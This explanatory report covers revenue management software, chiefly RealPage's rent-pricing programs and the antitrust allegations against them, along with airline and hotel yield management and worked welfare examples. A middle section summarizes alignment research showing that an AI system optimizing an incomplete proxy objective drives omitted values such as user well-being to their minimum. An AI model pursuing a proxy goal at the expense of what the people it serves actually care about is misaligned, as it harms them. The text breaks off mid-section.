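# Proxy objectives in revenue management software: how optimizers trade social welfare for revenue

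## What revenue management software does and what its objective leaves out

Revenue management means setting prices, or the number of units for sale at each price, to earn the most revenue from a fixed stock of seats, rooms or homes. Airlines developed the first rules for it in the 1970s. Hotels followed, and many large American landlords now use similar software to price apartments every day.

In June 2023, during the busy summer leasing season, one of those landlords had a lot of apartments to fill, but RealPage's software was not cutting rents by much. The landlord complained to RealPage, "Something in your model is broken." RealPage replied that the program still calculated more revenue from leasing fewer units at higher prices. The exchange appears in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), the amended complaint in an antitrust case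 that the federal government and ten states brought against RealPage and six large landlords.

### Stock that expires

An airline cannot sell a seat after the plane has left, just as a hotel cannot sell last night's room and a landlord cannot rent out an apartment for a month that has passed. Most of their costs are also fixed, since the plane flies and the mortgage is due whether or not anyone buys. So when the alternative is no sale at all, almost any price is better for the seller than leaving the seat or room empty.

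An airline also loses money if it makes the opposite mistake and sells every seat early at a low fare, because it then has none left for the business traveler who books the night before and would have paid three times as much. Revenue management means repeatedly weighing these two mistakes against each other, using forecasts rather than intuition.

Apartments differ from seats because a lease fixes the rent for a long time, most often twelve months. A landlord who cuts the rent to fill an apartment in May collects the lower rent until the following spring. That gives the landlord some reason to wait for a tenant who will pay more, and it makes it harder for an outsider to judge whether a vacancy is a mistake or a sensible risk.

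RealPage has licensed three programs to landlords: YieldStar, its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which originated at another company. YieldStar and AIRM produce a new recommended rent every night for each group of similar apartments in a building, and a manager at the landlord reviews it. RealPage estimates that it has at least 80 percent of the American market for commercial software of this kind. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) used old industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles to work out which management companies had adopted pricing software. They estimate that by the end of 2019, adopters managed about 30 percent of the rental units in buildings with 20 or more apartments.

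### Who is involved

Four parties have a stake in the prices. The vendor writes and licenses the software. The client firm (an airline, hotel or landlord) pays for the license and charges the prices. Customers pay them to fly, stay or rent. The fourth party is everyone else the prices affect. In housing, that includes people who looked at an apartment and could not afford it, tenants in nearby buildings, and competing landlords.

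In housing, the client is often two firms, a building's owner and the company that manages it, and they may want different things from a pricing program. Willow Bridge, one of the landlords in the federal case, manages more than 240,000 apartments, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on its settlement, and some of the owners it works for compete with each other. (Like the government's filings, this report uses "landlords" for owners, operators and managers.)

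One landlord told RealPage that within eleven months of adopting YieldStar it had raised rents by more than 25 percent and had "brought the rest of the Comps rents up with us", referring to comparable buildings nearby. This is a customer's own account of its success, and rents in the area may have been rising anyway. But if the account is even partly right, the landlord's use of the software also raised rents for other landlords' tenants.

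### What the program maximizes

An optimizer needs a number to maximize, but what its users or society want from a building is hard to quantify. Designers therefore choose a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that usually moves in the same direction as what people want. For example, an owner may want a building that stays profitable for thirty years, with tenants who renew and speak well of it, while the program maximizes expected rent over the coming months.

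Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. Test scores give a school some information about learning until teachers start drilling pupils for the test.

To see what revenue leaves out takes four more terms, and one imaginary building of 100 apartments will do for all of them.

Occupancy is the share of available units that people rent. With 94 tenants, the building has an occupancy of 94 percent.

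Elasticity is the percentage change in demand when the price changes by 1 percent. If raising the rent by 1 percent reduces the number of applicants by 2 percent, the elasticity is minus 2, and economists call demand elastic. If it reduces the number by only half a percent, demand is inelastic, and a landlord can raise the rent while losing few tenants. RealPage uses the word in much the same sense for its estimate of how demand for particular apartments responds to their rent.

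Consumer surplus is the most that buyers were willing to pay, minus what they paid. A renter who is willing to pay up to $1,800 a month and pays $1,500 has a surplus of $300 a month.

Welfare, or total surplus, is the value buyers place on what they get minus the cost of providing it, regardless of who gains. Suppose a renter values an apartment at $1,800 a month and pays $1,500, and the tenancy costs the landlord $400 a month in repairs, utilities and wear. The tenancy then creates $1,400 of welfare a month, of which the landlord gets $1,100 and the renter $300.

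If the landlord now raises the rent to $1,700 and the renter stays, welfare is still $1,400, but $200 has moved from the renter to the landlord. If the renter leaves and nobody else moves in, the whole $1,400 is lost. People arguing about rent software often conflate these two harms. A tenant has good reason to object to the first, even though total welfare does not change. The second is waste in the economist's strict sense, because nobody gets the $1,400.

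A program that maximizes revenue records neither harm properly. It counts the $200 transfer only as a gain and the empty apartment as a loss of $1,500 in rent, which higher rents from the other 93 tenants can offset. It omits the renter's $300 loss entirely.

### Three gaps

The trouble with a proxy can enter at three places.

One gap is between what the client wants and what is good for society. A theater owner who can sell 300 seats at $60 or 400 seats at $40 takes in $18,000 the first way and $16,000 the second. The owner picks $60, and the pricing works as intended, but a hundred seats sit empty while a hundred people who would gladly have paid $40 stay home. RealPage's reply to the landlord in June 2023 describes the same sort of choice with apartments.

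The vendor's program can also optimize for something other than what the client wants. A similar conflict arises when someone sells a house through an agent on commission. The seller wants the last $10,000, but the agent, who would get a few hundred dollars of it, may prefer to close this week. The Department of Justice alleges that RealPage's apartment programs included guardrails, fixed rules that override the price the optimizer calculated, and that some of these rules blocked rent cuts the program's own calculation favored for the landlord. The government also quotes a RealPage vice president on the "greater good in everybody succeeding" when landlords do not compete in ways that hold the industry back. A vendor with many clients in one city could well care about how they all do together, while a landlord with a half-empty building may care more about filling it.

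The software can also make plain errors because its model doesn't match the world. A navigation app with last year's map sends a driver to a bridge that has since closed, although the driver and the app's maker both want the car to arrive. In another exchange from 2023, a building had too many vacancies and its competitors were cutting their rents, yet AIRM recommended increases. A senior RealPage executive explained that there was not "much elasticity" between the current rent and the recommended one, meaning the model predicted that the building would lose few tenants at the higher rent. The executive's answer doesn't show whether the owner stood to gain from a correct prediction or was losing tenants because of a bad one.

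A model can be wrong about the market because its vendor wants a particular result. The complaint also describes a building whose list of "peer" properties included some more than 100 miles away, in another metropolitan area, though there were suitable competitors within five miles. According to the government, RealPage chose the distant buildings on purpose, because the property would have ranked at the top of the market against its true neighbors, and the program would have had less room to recommend increases.

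Better data and forecasts can correct a program's inaccurate picture of the market. A client who discovers that the program pursues a different goal from their own can complain, change the settings or switch vendors, if there is a better one. Neither remedy helps the hundred people outside the theater. Only the gap between the client's interests and society's can exist when the software works exactly as the client wishes, and closing the other two gaps can widen or narrow it. A more accurate program lets the client keep prices high more often, but also lets them cut a price sooner when it is so high that it benefits no one. Calder-Wang and Kim found that in the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with pricing software charged lower rents and had fewer vacancies than similar buildings without it.

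### From airlines to apartments

- 1972: Ken Littlewood, of the British airline BOAC, published a rule for deciding when to stop selling cheap tickets.
- 1978: The United States deregulated its airlines, which could soon set their own fares.
- 1985: American Airlines launched deep-discount fares against its new low-cost rivals and relied on software to limit how many seats it sold at them.
- Late 1980s and 1990s: Hotel chains, Marriott prominent among them, adapted the airlines' methods to rooms.
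- 2000s: YieldStar and LRO brought the methods to apartment buildings. Calder-Wang and Kim document rapid growth from 2005, the year their data begin.
- December 2017: RealPage, which already owned YieldStar, bought LRO. More than 95 percent of the apartment managers using pricing software were then its customers.
- 2020: RealPage launched AIRM.
- Late 2022: Renters began to file class actions against RealPage and, in time, about 50 large owners and operators.
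- August 2024: The Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage. In January 2025 they added six landlords.

### How good the evidence is

The people who built the airline and hotel systems described much of their work in journals, and anyone can check the mathematics. Outsiders know how the apartment programs work mainly from the government's complaint, which is one side's case and has not been tried in court.

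RealPage settled the federal claims against it without a trial, a ruling on any issue of fact or law, or any admission, according to the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025). A federal judge has since approved the settlement, WSOC-TV reported in 2026. A court has also approved settlements in the renters' class actions, Strupp reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). According to the official website for those settlements, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the court had not decided who was right, and the settling companies denied wrongdoing.

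RealPage may still face a trial. Nine states are pursuing their own claims against the company, and a court has refused to dismiss the case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (October 2, 2026). The ruling lets the claims proceed but doesn't decide whether they are true. In the District of Columbia's separate suit, the judge has vacated the jury trial date of March 29, 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

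RealPage disputes the central charge. Its lawyer Stephen Weissman said "we deny any wrongdoing" in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. The Real Deal's *RealPage settles antitrust lawsuit with DOJ* (2025) reported that the company says its data had historically pushed rents down.

Some parts of the government's complaint are more reliable than others. Much of it consists of quotations from RealPage's own emails, training slides and client presentations, which are unlikely to be invented. But the government's lawyers chose them from a much larger set of documents, and a support employee's explanation to an angry customer may simplify what the code does. Claims about purpose, such as that RealPage designed its guardrails to keep rents high, are the lawyers' interpretation of that material. Their interpretation may be right, but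 no judge or jury has weighed it against RealPage's.

Calder-Wang and Kim studied rents and occupancy in the 50 largest metropolitan areas, independently of the government's account. Their tests favor the view that users of the same software priced as if they were one firm, which added about $25 a month to the rent of an average unit in 2019. They had no access to the algorithms, so they cannot explain how such an outcome arises, and they take no position on whether it was legal. Their data stop at the end of 2019. AIRM came out the following year, and the landlords' complaints about rents that would not fall date from 2022 and 2023, so the best statistics and the most revealing documents cover different years and, in part, different software.

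## Why the price that earns most can leave homes empty

RealPage told the landlord in June 2023 that fewer leases at higher rents would bring in more money. That can be true, depending on how many renters the higher rents drive away.

### A building of 100 apartments

The building in this example is invented. It has 100 identical apartments, the landlord charges the same rent for all of them, and the number of people who want one (Q) falls as the monthly rent (p) rises:

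Q = 180 − 0.1p

A hypothetical building has 100 apartments and loses one renter for every $10 increase in rent. At $800 a month, 100 people want an apartment, so the building is full and the landlord takes in $80,000. At $900, only 90 people want one, but the landlord takes in $81,000. No other single rent brings in more, so a program that maximizes revenue recommends $900, which leaves ten apartments empty.

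The landlord gives up $8,000 a month from ten apartments and collects $9,000 more from the other 90, a gain of $1,000. The 90 renters who stay pay that extra $9,000. The ten who leave were willing to pay $850 on average for apartments that cost them $800, so they lose about $50 each, or $500 together. Renters lose $9,500 in total and the landlord gains $1,000, so welfare falls by $8,500 a month. That equals the value of the ten apartments now sitting empty, which were worth an average of $850 a month to the renters who left.

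So far, an occupied apartment has cost the landlord nothing to serve. Suppose instead that it costs $100 a month in water, repairs and wear. Raising the rent from $800 to $900 still empties ten apartments, but that now saves the landlord $1,000, bringing the total gain in profit to $2,000. Renters still lose $9,500, so welfare falls by $7,500. The landlord would earn even more at $950, where profit peaks with 15 apartments empty.

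| Monthly rent | Apartments rented | Revenue | Profit | Consumer surplus | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | 100 | $80,000 | $70,000 | $50,000 | $120,000 |
| $900 | 90 | $81,000 | $72,000 | $40,500 | $112,500 |
| $950 | 85 | $80,750 | $72,250 | $36,125 | $108,375 |

(Profit and welfare here include the $100 service cost but leave out the mortgage and other fixed costs, which are the same in every row.)

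### When a full building earns less

To attract the hundredth tenant, the landlord has to lower the rent from $810 to $800, and the other 99 tenants then pay $10 less each. The landlord gains $800 from the new tenant but loses $990 from the others, and ends up $190 worse off. Economists call the change in revenue from one more sale "marginal revenue." In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) use it to explain why a seller with no competitors leaves some buyers unserved even when they would pay more than the cost of serving them.

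The general condition takes one line of calculus. Revenue is R = pQ. Write e for the size of the elasticity, ignoring its minus sign. Then:

dR/dp = Q + p(dQ/dp) = Q(1 − e)

Raising the rent increases revenue as long as the elasticity, e, is below one. At $800 the invented building has an elasticity of 0.8, so a 1 percent increase in rent loses the landlord 0.8 percent of the tenants but still increases revenue. At $900 the elasticity reaches one, and raising the rent further no longer increases revenue.

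With no service cost, a landlord who cares only about revenue will leave apartments empty only if demand is inelastic at the rent that would just fill the building. If demand were instead Q = 260 − 0.2p, the building would still fill at $800, but the elasticity there would be 1.6. Raising the rent to $900 would lose 20 tenants and $8,000 of revenue, so the same program would fill every apartment. In the 2023 exchange about a building with too many vacancies, the RealPage executive who did not see "much elasticity" between the current and recommended rents was making a claim about this elasticity.

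The condition assumes that marginal revenue falls steadily as the landlord fills more apartments. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that this is usual but not guaranteed. If three buyers would pay at most $16, $6 and $5 for an item, the seller earns most by charging $16 and selling one. But going from two sales to three raises revenue from $12 to $15, which makes selling to all three look right.

The condition is easier to meet when each occupied apartment costs the landlord c to service. Raising the rent p then increases profit whenever the elasticity of demand e is below p/(p − c). At a rent of $800 and a service cost of $100, the threshold is about 1.14, so a landlord could profit from raising the rent and leaving some apartments empty even if demand is slightly elastic.

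A single building usually faces more elastic demand than a whole city does, because its renters can go to a rival building. A landlord acting alone is therefore less likely to gain by leaving apartments empty, at least while those rivals have vacancies.

### Other reasons for a vacancy

Many vacancies have nothing to do with revenue-maximizing prices. When a tenant moves out, it takes time to paint the apartment and find someone new. In 2022, 17.2 percent of vacant rental units already had a tenant waiting to move in, and another 29.9 percent had been empty for less than a month, according to *The Relationship Between Vacancy and Rent Growth in Apartments*, from NMHC, an apartment industry group. The market was unusually tight at the start of 2022, so these shares may be lower in other years.

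Turnover also costs money. If cleaning, repainting and advertising come to $1,200, they add $100 a month to the landlord's costs over a new twelve-month lease, so some low offers are no longer worth accepting. The same cost discourages raising a current tenant's rent, since the landlord will have to pay it if the increase makes the tenant leave.

A landlord may also leave a home empty because a higher-paying tenant might come along. Suppose an applicant offers $1,500 a month for a year. Waiting a week costs about $350 in rent, but a tenant who pays $1,700 would bring in about $2,350 more over the remaining 51 weeks. If the landlord can still find someone at $1,500 after that week, waiting raises expected revenue as long as the chance of getting the better tenant is above about 15 percent. That threshold is fairly low because the lease is long.

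Doane, Froeb and colleagues, in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, call this the option value of spare capacity. Leaving the home empty for a week may also benefit society if the second applicant really does value it at $200 a month more.

Hotels face a similar problem. *A Hotel Capacity Utilization Model* (1995) describes a hotel with a fixed number of rooms, no competitors and uncertain demand. At the price that maximizes its expected profit, the hotel always expects some rooms to stay empty. But it may sell far below its published rates to a customer who is certain to come.

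The value of waiting depends on how uncertain the landlord is about demand, and software can reduce that uncertainty. Doane and colleagues argue that better forecasts lead landlords to accept lower rents and fill more apartments. Owning more apartments should have a similar effect, because random arrivals average out over more units. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, simulated landlords whose tenants arrive at random and stay for uncertain periods, and found that larger landlords kept occupancy higher and prices lower. These results come from a model, and Froeb and Tschantz have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. The mechanism is still plausible, so a vacancy rate alone can't show whether a program is holding back homes.

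### Where the ten renters go

The $8,500 loss in the example covers only one building. The true loss depends on where the ten people who left end up living.

Suppose the building across the street has ten similar apartments empty at $800, and all ten renters take them. They still lose $500 between them because they preferred the first building. The second landlord now collects $8,000 a month from apartments that were earning nothing, which reduces the total welfare loss from $8,500 to $500. The other 90 renters still lose $9,000 to the first landlord.

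If the ten move back in with their parents or crowd in with friends, no other landlord gains and the full $8,500 loss remains. If they instead outbid other people for homes that were already occupied, someone else eventually goes without one, and rents rise for tenants in other buildings.

The housing stock can't grow quickly enough to change this. According to *Price Elasticities of Housing Supply*, the number of homes is fixed in the short run, but the number occupied responds to demand. When demand rises, new households form and move into homes that would otherwise stand empty. Higher rents can have the opposite effect, for example by keeping a 25-year-old in their parents' home.

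Doane and colleagues report that average occupancy in American apartments was 94.3 percent in February 2026. At that rate, a typical building of 100 apartments would have five or six vacancies, some already promised to new tenants. Ten renters displaced from one building might find apartments nearby, but if every building in the neighborhood raised its rent at once, most displaced renters would not. When nearby buildings are full, a building's tenants also have fewer places to go, so demand for its apartments is less elastic and leaving some empty is more profitable.

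### Revenue, profit and welfare as goals

The same rent maximizes revenue and profit when an extra tenant costs nothing to serve. Otherwise, the profit-maximizing rent is at least as high as the revenue-maximizing one. In the table, the landlord would choose $950 to maximize profit, while a program that maximizes revenue sets the rent at $900, which leaves renters better off.

The same rent meets all three goals when demand is elastic enough that filling the building also earns the most, and every tenant values the apartment at more than it costs the landlord to house them. This is probably common. In these cases, a program that maximizes revenue doesn't reduce welfare, and it raises welfare somewhat if the landlord had set the rent too high out of habit.

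Occupancy would also be a flawed objective. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a seller who maximizes output without losing money and ends up producing more than is best for welfare. A landlord who did the same would accept a tenant who values an apartment at $60 a month even though serving that tenant costs $100. This is unlikely when rents are near $800, but it matters more for a hotel, which has to clean the room every day.

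A legal limit on the rent can also bring the goals together. If the landlord in the example may not charge more than $800, renting out the hundredth apartment no longer means giving up $10 from everyone else, because the landlord couldn't have charged them $810 anyway. The hundredth tenant now adds the full $800 and the building fills. Osborne and Rubinstein show this for any seller without competitors, provided the limit is set at the right level. (The example holds the number of apartments fixed, so it leaves out any effect on construction.)

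So does charging different people different rents, which economists call price discrimination. Suppose the landlord keeps the rent at $900 but offers students a rent of $800, and the only students are the ten people who would have left. Revenue rises to $89,000. Compared with a single rent of $900, nobody is worse off, ten more people have homes, and welfare is $8,500 higher if there is no service cost. Compared with a single rent of $800, welfare is the same but 90 renters pay $100 more. Whether the discount helps renters therefore depends on which rent the landlord would have charged without it.

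Landlords can already charge tenants different rents to some extent, because leases begin at different times. A landlord with 90 signed leases at $900 could rent the last ten apartments at $800 this month without lowering the other rents. The risk is that the 90 tenants see the lower rent advertised and ask for it at renewal. If few of them would, the single-rent example overstates how much a landlord gains by leaving apartments empty.

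Airlines are the best-measured case. *The Welfare Effects of Dynamic Pricing* (Williams, 2021) tracked daily fares and seats for more than 12,000 flights on US routes where only one airline flew nonstop. It then used a demand model to estimate what would happen if the airline had to charge the same fare throughout the sales period. Because business travelers book late and are willing to pay a lot, the airline would set that fare too high for many leisure travelers and hold too many seats for late bookers.

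Letting fares change over time raised the number of seats sold by 2.7 percent, mainly by lowering fares for leisure travelers. Business travelers paid much more, and consumers as a whole lost 6.3 percent of their surplus. The airlines' extra revenue outweighed that loss, so total welfare rose by 1 percent. Welfare fell on some routes where fares responded mainly to late travelers' willingness to pay more, and much less to whether a flight was filling up faster or slower than expected.

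This fits the general rule in *Does everyone have a price?* (2025) that price discrimination usually has to bring in many previously unserved customers to improve welfare. Consumers can lose even when total welfare rises. *Price Discrimination in International Airline Markets* (2021) estimates that if airlines could set separate prices for business and leisure travelers, airline surplus would rise by 6 percent and total surplus by 4 percent, while consumer surplus would fall by about 3 percent.

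### What happens to whatever the objective omits

The idea that an optimizer will sacrifice whatever its objective omits is old. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of it for artificial intelligence in general. Its main example is a system that recommends content to users.

In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Each attribute has a minimum level, and resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine a fixed objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine pursues it as far as it can.

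Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine reaches a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective will be at its lowest level. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Gains elsewhere could make up for that, but the paper's second theorem gives conditions under which the result is disastrous. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Optimizing any incomplete objective then eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. In the recommendation example, the designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the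 community, but the objective includes only revenue and engagement. The designer benefits at first, but the benefits level off and the losses in diversity and well-being eventually outweigh them.

Pricing software that maximizes revenue meets the model's main assumption because its objective omits consumer surplus. Other assumptions fit less well. Managers override recommendations and change settings, so the objective is less fixed and the optimization less relentless than in the model.

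Charging everyone the same rent also limits how much the program can take. At $900, the renters in the invented building still have $40,500 of surplus. The program can't turn any of it into revenue because a higher rent would drive out too many people, so the small trade in the proof isn't available. If the program could instead charge each renter the most that renter would pay, the trade would be possible, and the program would fill all 100 apartments and collect $130,000. The renters would have no surplus, as the first theorem predicts. Total welfare would be as high as possible, but someone who cares what tenants have left after paying the rent would call it the worst possible outcome.

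The second theorem's unlimited losses don't apply to rents, because renters can refuse a lease. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects more generally that the theorem shows only that optimization would be terrible if the omitted attributes could fall far enough, and often they can't. Neth also finds the theorem's conditions too strict, since they exclude any case where losses are limited. Under Neth's simpler test, maximizing the objective will do harm if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every outcome that puts it at the minimum is worse than today. For rents, the result of this test again depends on how much weight tenants get.

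Adding the missing attribute to the objective may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that even an objective that includes everything people care about can lead to a bad outcome if it weighs the attributes wrongly. In the paper's hypothetical example, a restaurant program values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but ends up serving as many meals as it can with no regard for satisfaction. The theorem establishes that such objectives exist, but not how often a designer would pick one.

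The invented building shows how much the weight given to occupancy matters. Suppose the program maximizes revenue plus a bonus for every occupied apartment, with no service cost. A bonus of $20 lowers the recommended rent from $900 to $890 and fills one more apartment, but filling all ten requires a bonus of $200. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that its software takes occupancy into account even if the bonus is too small to fill the building.

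Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that an imperfect objective becomes more dangerous as the optimizer becomes more capable, and that limiting this capability by the right amount can produce good results. They are writing about systems far more capable than a rent program, with a vast range of possible actions. A program that can only raise or lower rents has far fewer ways to do something unexpected.

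Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either holding the omitted attributes at their current levels or revising the objective at regular intervals. In the example, a rule holding occupancy at 100 percent would keep the rent at $800. Neth's more modest advice is to stop optimizing when things start to get worse, which requires someone to notice the decline.

At a rent of $700 a month, 110 people want the 100 apartments in the invented building. Raising the rent to $800 brings the landlord $10,000 more a month, and every apartment stays occupied. Raising it again to $900 brings in another $1,000 a month but leaves ten apartments empty. Because revenue rises with both increases, a manager who watches only revenue would see no reason to stop at $800.

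## How airline and hotel software learned to hold capacity back

Unlike the landlord in the invented building, who knew exactly how many people would rent at each price, an airline has to decide how many cheap tickets to sell before it knows how many travelers will come later and pay more. Airlines settled on a rule for deliberately turning away some early buyers, and their software still uses versions of it.

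### Littlewood's rule

In the early 1970s BOAC offered "earlybird" fares to passengers who booked at least 21 days ahead. The airline then had to decide how many seats to keep for late passengers paying full fare. McGill and van Ryzin explain in *Revenue Management* (1999) that it could not reserve the same share of seats on every flight, because booking patterns varied too much with the route, the season and the time of day.

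Ken Littlewood's *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings*, presented in October 1972, proposed maximizing the revenue from a flight instead of the number of passengers on it. Earlier research had concentrated on overbooking, in which an airline tries to fill the plane by selling more tickets than it has seats, because some passengers never show up. An airline that maximized revenue could have good reason to turn a passenger away while it still had seats.

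Revenue was a proxy even for the airline, whose goal was profit, but McGill and van Ryzin consider the two close enough in most situations because an extra passenger costs an airline so little.

To derive the rule, suppose there are two fares, a discount fare d and a full fare f, and that discount buyers book first. Someone asks for a discount ticket. Selling it brings in d for certain. Refusing keeps the seat for a full-fare buyer, but the airline earns f from it only if enough of them turn up. Write D for the number of full-fare buyers who will eventually want a seat. The airline should protect a yth seat for them as long as:

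f × P(D ≥ y) > d

Dividing both sides by f gives Littlewood's rule, under which an airline keeps a seat for a late full-fare buyer while the chance of selling it at full fare exceeds the ratio of the discount fare to the full fare.

Suppose a plane has 100 seats, a discount fare of $100, a full fare of $300, and more than enough discount buyers to fill it. Full-fare demand averages 40 with a standard deviation of 10, so it falls between 30 and 50 on about two flights in three. Protecting a seat for a full-fare buyer makes sense if the chance of selling it exceeds one third, the ratio of the fares. The chance that at least 44 full-fare buyers will come is about 36 percent, so the 44th protected seat brings in about $109 on average, more than the $100 from a discount sale. For the 45th seat, the chance is just under 33 percent and the average is only $98. The airline therefore protects 44 seats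 and sells 56 at the discount.

On average about 38 full-fare buyers take the 44 protected seats, and about six seats fly empty that discount buyers wanted.

| Seats protected | Full-fare tickets sold | Empty seats | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29.2 | 0.8 | $15,750 |
| 40 | 36.0 | 4.0 | $16,800 |
| 44 | 37.7 | 6.3 | $16,910 |
| 50 | 39.2 | 10.8 | $16,750 |
| 60 | 39.9 | 20.1 | $15,970 |

(All figures are averages over many flights.)

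Revenue hardly changes near its maximum. A program that maximizes revenue protects 44 seats, although protecting 40 would let about two more people fly and cost the airline about $110 a flight, or 0.6 percent of revenue.

The six empty seats may be justified from society's point of view, because nobody knew in advance which flights would have them. A planner maximizing welfare would also hold seats for late travelers, but would compare how much each group values the trip instead of what each pays. If discount buyers valued it at $200 on average and full-fare buyers at $400, the ratio would be one half and the right number of seats to protect would be 40. If the values were $120 and $600, the right number would be 48. Littlewood's rule can hold back too many seats or too few, depending on how well fares reflect those values.

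The airline could sell the last six seats for $100 on the day of departure. That would fill them, but travelers who now pay $300 would soon learn to wait.

The rule also assumes that discount buyers all book first, that no one cancels, and that passengers don't book in groups, none of which is true of real flights. McGill and van Ryzin cite simulations from 1976 in which applying the rule several times before departure did about as well as a more complex method that allowed discount and full-fare buyers to book in any order. The assumption that full-fare demand doesn't depend on how many discount tickets are for sale has caused more trouble.

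### American Airlines and its surplus seats

Until the late 1970s, airlines needed the US government's approval to change domestic fares. American Airlines introduced its first "Super Saver" discount in 1977, as the regulator began to relax the rules. INFORMS's *A Brief History of Revenue Management and Pricing* credits the idea to Robert Crandall, then an executive at American and later its chief. Most of American's flights left with empty seats, and filling one cost the airline almost nothing. Crandall called these "surplus seats" and wanted to sell them at the prices a low-cost airline would charge.

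American sold its cheap tickets only to people who booked 30 days ahead and stayed over a weekend, to keep business travelers from buying them. It chose these conditions, which had nothing to do with the cost of the flight, because a family on holiday could meet them easily and a salesperson who wanted to be home on Friday night could not.

After deregulation in 1978, low-cost airlines such as People Express entered the market, and occasional discounts were no longer enough. American couldn't afford to match the low fares on every seat, so it had to work out how many seats on each flight were surplus. Its reservation system, SABRE, already held records of how business travelers booked. According to INFORMS, American began using a version of Littlewood's rule for two fares in 1982 and completed the full system, DINAMO, in 1988.

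Donald Burr, who ran People Express, said the company had made money from the day it started "until American came at us with Ultimate Super Savers," according to MIT OpenCourseWare teaching material. People Express was soon losing $50 million a month. Burr had an obvious reason to blame a rival's fares rather than his own company's decisions, but INFORMS also credits American's system with putting People Express out of business in 1987.

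*Yield Management at American Airlines* (Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, 1992) reports that American estimated its gain at $1.4 billion over three years and expected more than $500 million a year to follow. The figure covers overbooking and connecting traffic as well as discount seats. American produced the estimate itself and had set up a subsidiary to sell this kind of software to others. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show how much of the money came from passengers who would otherwise have stayed home and how much came from existing passengers paying higher fares.

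Fares from the period suggest that both happened. The average full fare rose from 13.6 cents a mile in 1978 to 21.3 cents in 1990, after inflation, while the average discount fare fell from 9 cents to 7.4. A consulting firm that worked on airline pricing supplied these numbers for the Los Angeles Times' *New Corporate Pricing Tool Could Be Costly to Consumers*. Many other things changed in those years, including the number of airlines, so the software can't explain all of the change in fares.

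As the gap between the fares widens, Littlewood's rule also recommends keeping more seats empty for late customers who pay the full fare. In 1978 the discount fare was about 66 percent of the full fare. With average full-fare demand of 40 seats and a standard deviation of 10, the rule would protect about 36 seats. By 1990 the discount fare was 35 percent of the full fare, and with the same demand the rule would protect about 44.

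### More fares and connecting flights

Airlines soon had many more than two fares. In the late 1980s Peter Belobaba, then a doctoral student at MIT, extended Littlewood's rule to handle them with a method called expected marginal seat revenue, or EMSR. For each fare, the most widely used version treats everyone who would pay more as a single group with an average fare and applies Littlewood's rule.

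Suppose the airline in the example adds a $200 fare, with demand averaging 20 and a standard deviation of 8. The program combines these buyers with the 40 who pay $300 into a group of 60 with an average fare of about $267. Littlewood's rule then protects 64 seats from $100 buyers, and a second calculation protects 36 of those from $200 buyers as well. The method is an approximation, and McGill and van Ryzin report that it works reasonably well with typical airline demand but can do arbitrarily badly with other patterns.

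Connecting passengers are harder to handle because each one takes a seat on two flights. Selling a seat from Fargo to Chicago may keep out someone flying from Fargo to Charlotte by way of Chicago. One solution is to give every flight a "bid price", an estimate of what its next seat could earn from someone else. If the bid prices are $80 for the first flight and $150 for the second, they total $230, so the airline refuses a connecting passenger who offers $210 and accepts one who offers $240.

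When the program stops selling $100 tickets, the cheapest ticket on the screen costs $200 or $300, and travelers rarely see this as anything but a fare increase. In 1994 Guillermo Gallego and Garrett van Ryzin published a mathematical treatment of this equivalence between withholding cheap tickets and raising the price. INFORMS describes their work as a building block of the field. It opened the way for software that sets prices directly, as the apartment programs do.

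### Revenue per available room

*Revenue Management in the Hotel Industry* (Hawkins and Chen, 2014) traces hotels' methods back to Littlewood's proposal. Hotels face the same problem as airlines, with an added complication, since a guest who books only Saturday night may block someone who wanted the room from Friday to Monday.

The usual measure of success is revenue per available room, or RevPAR, which is the average rate multiplied by occupancy. A hotel that charges $200 and fills 70 percent of its rooms has a RevPAR of $140. At $150 and 90 percent, its RevPAR is $135, so a program that maximizes RevPAR sets the higher rate.

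In a hotel with 100 rooms, that choice brings in $500 more a night and leaves 20 more rooms empty. Each of the 20 missing guests was willing to pay at least $150. If cleaning and laundry cost $30 a room per night, at least $2,400 of welfare is lost for a $500 gain in revenue, unless those guests find another place they like as much. The 70 remaining guests each pay $50 more.

A hotel can maximize RevPAR (revenue per available room) without filling its rooms, even though the formula includes occupancy. A full hotel charging $140 has the same RevPAR as one charging $200 with 30% of its rooms empty. Like any revenue target, RevPAR still favors full rooms slightly more than a profit target would. Hotels also compare their RevPAR with that of nearby competitors, and guests have brought price-fixing suits over software that competing hotels shared.

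### The spiral-down effect

Littlewood's rule needs a forecast of full-fare demand, which airlines make from past sales. Those sales depended partly on how many discount tickets the airline offered at the time.

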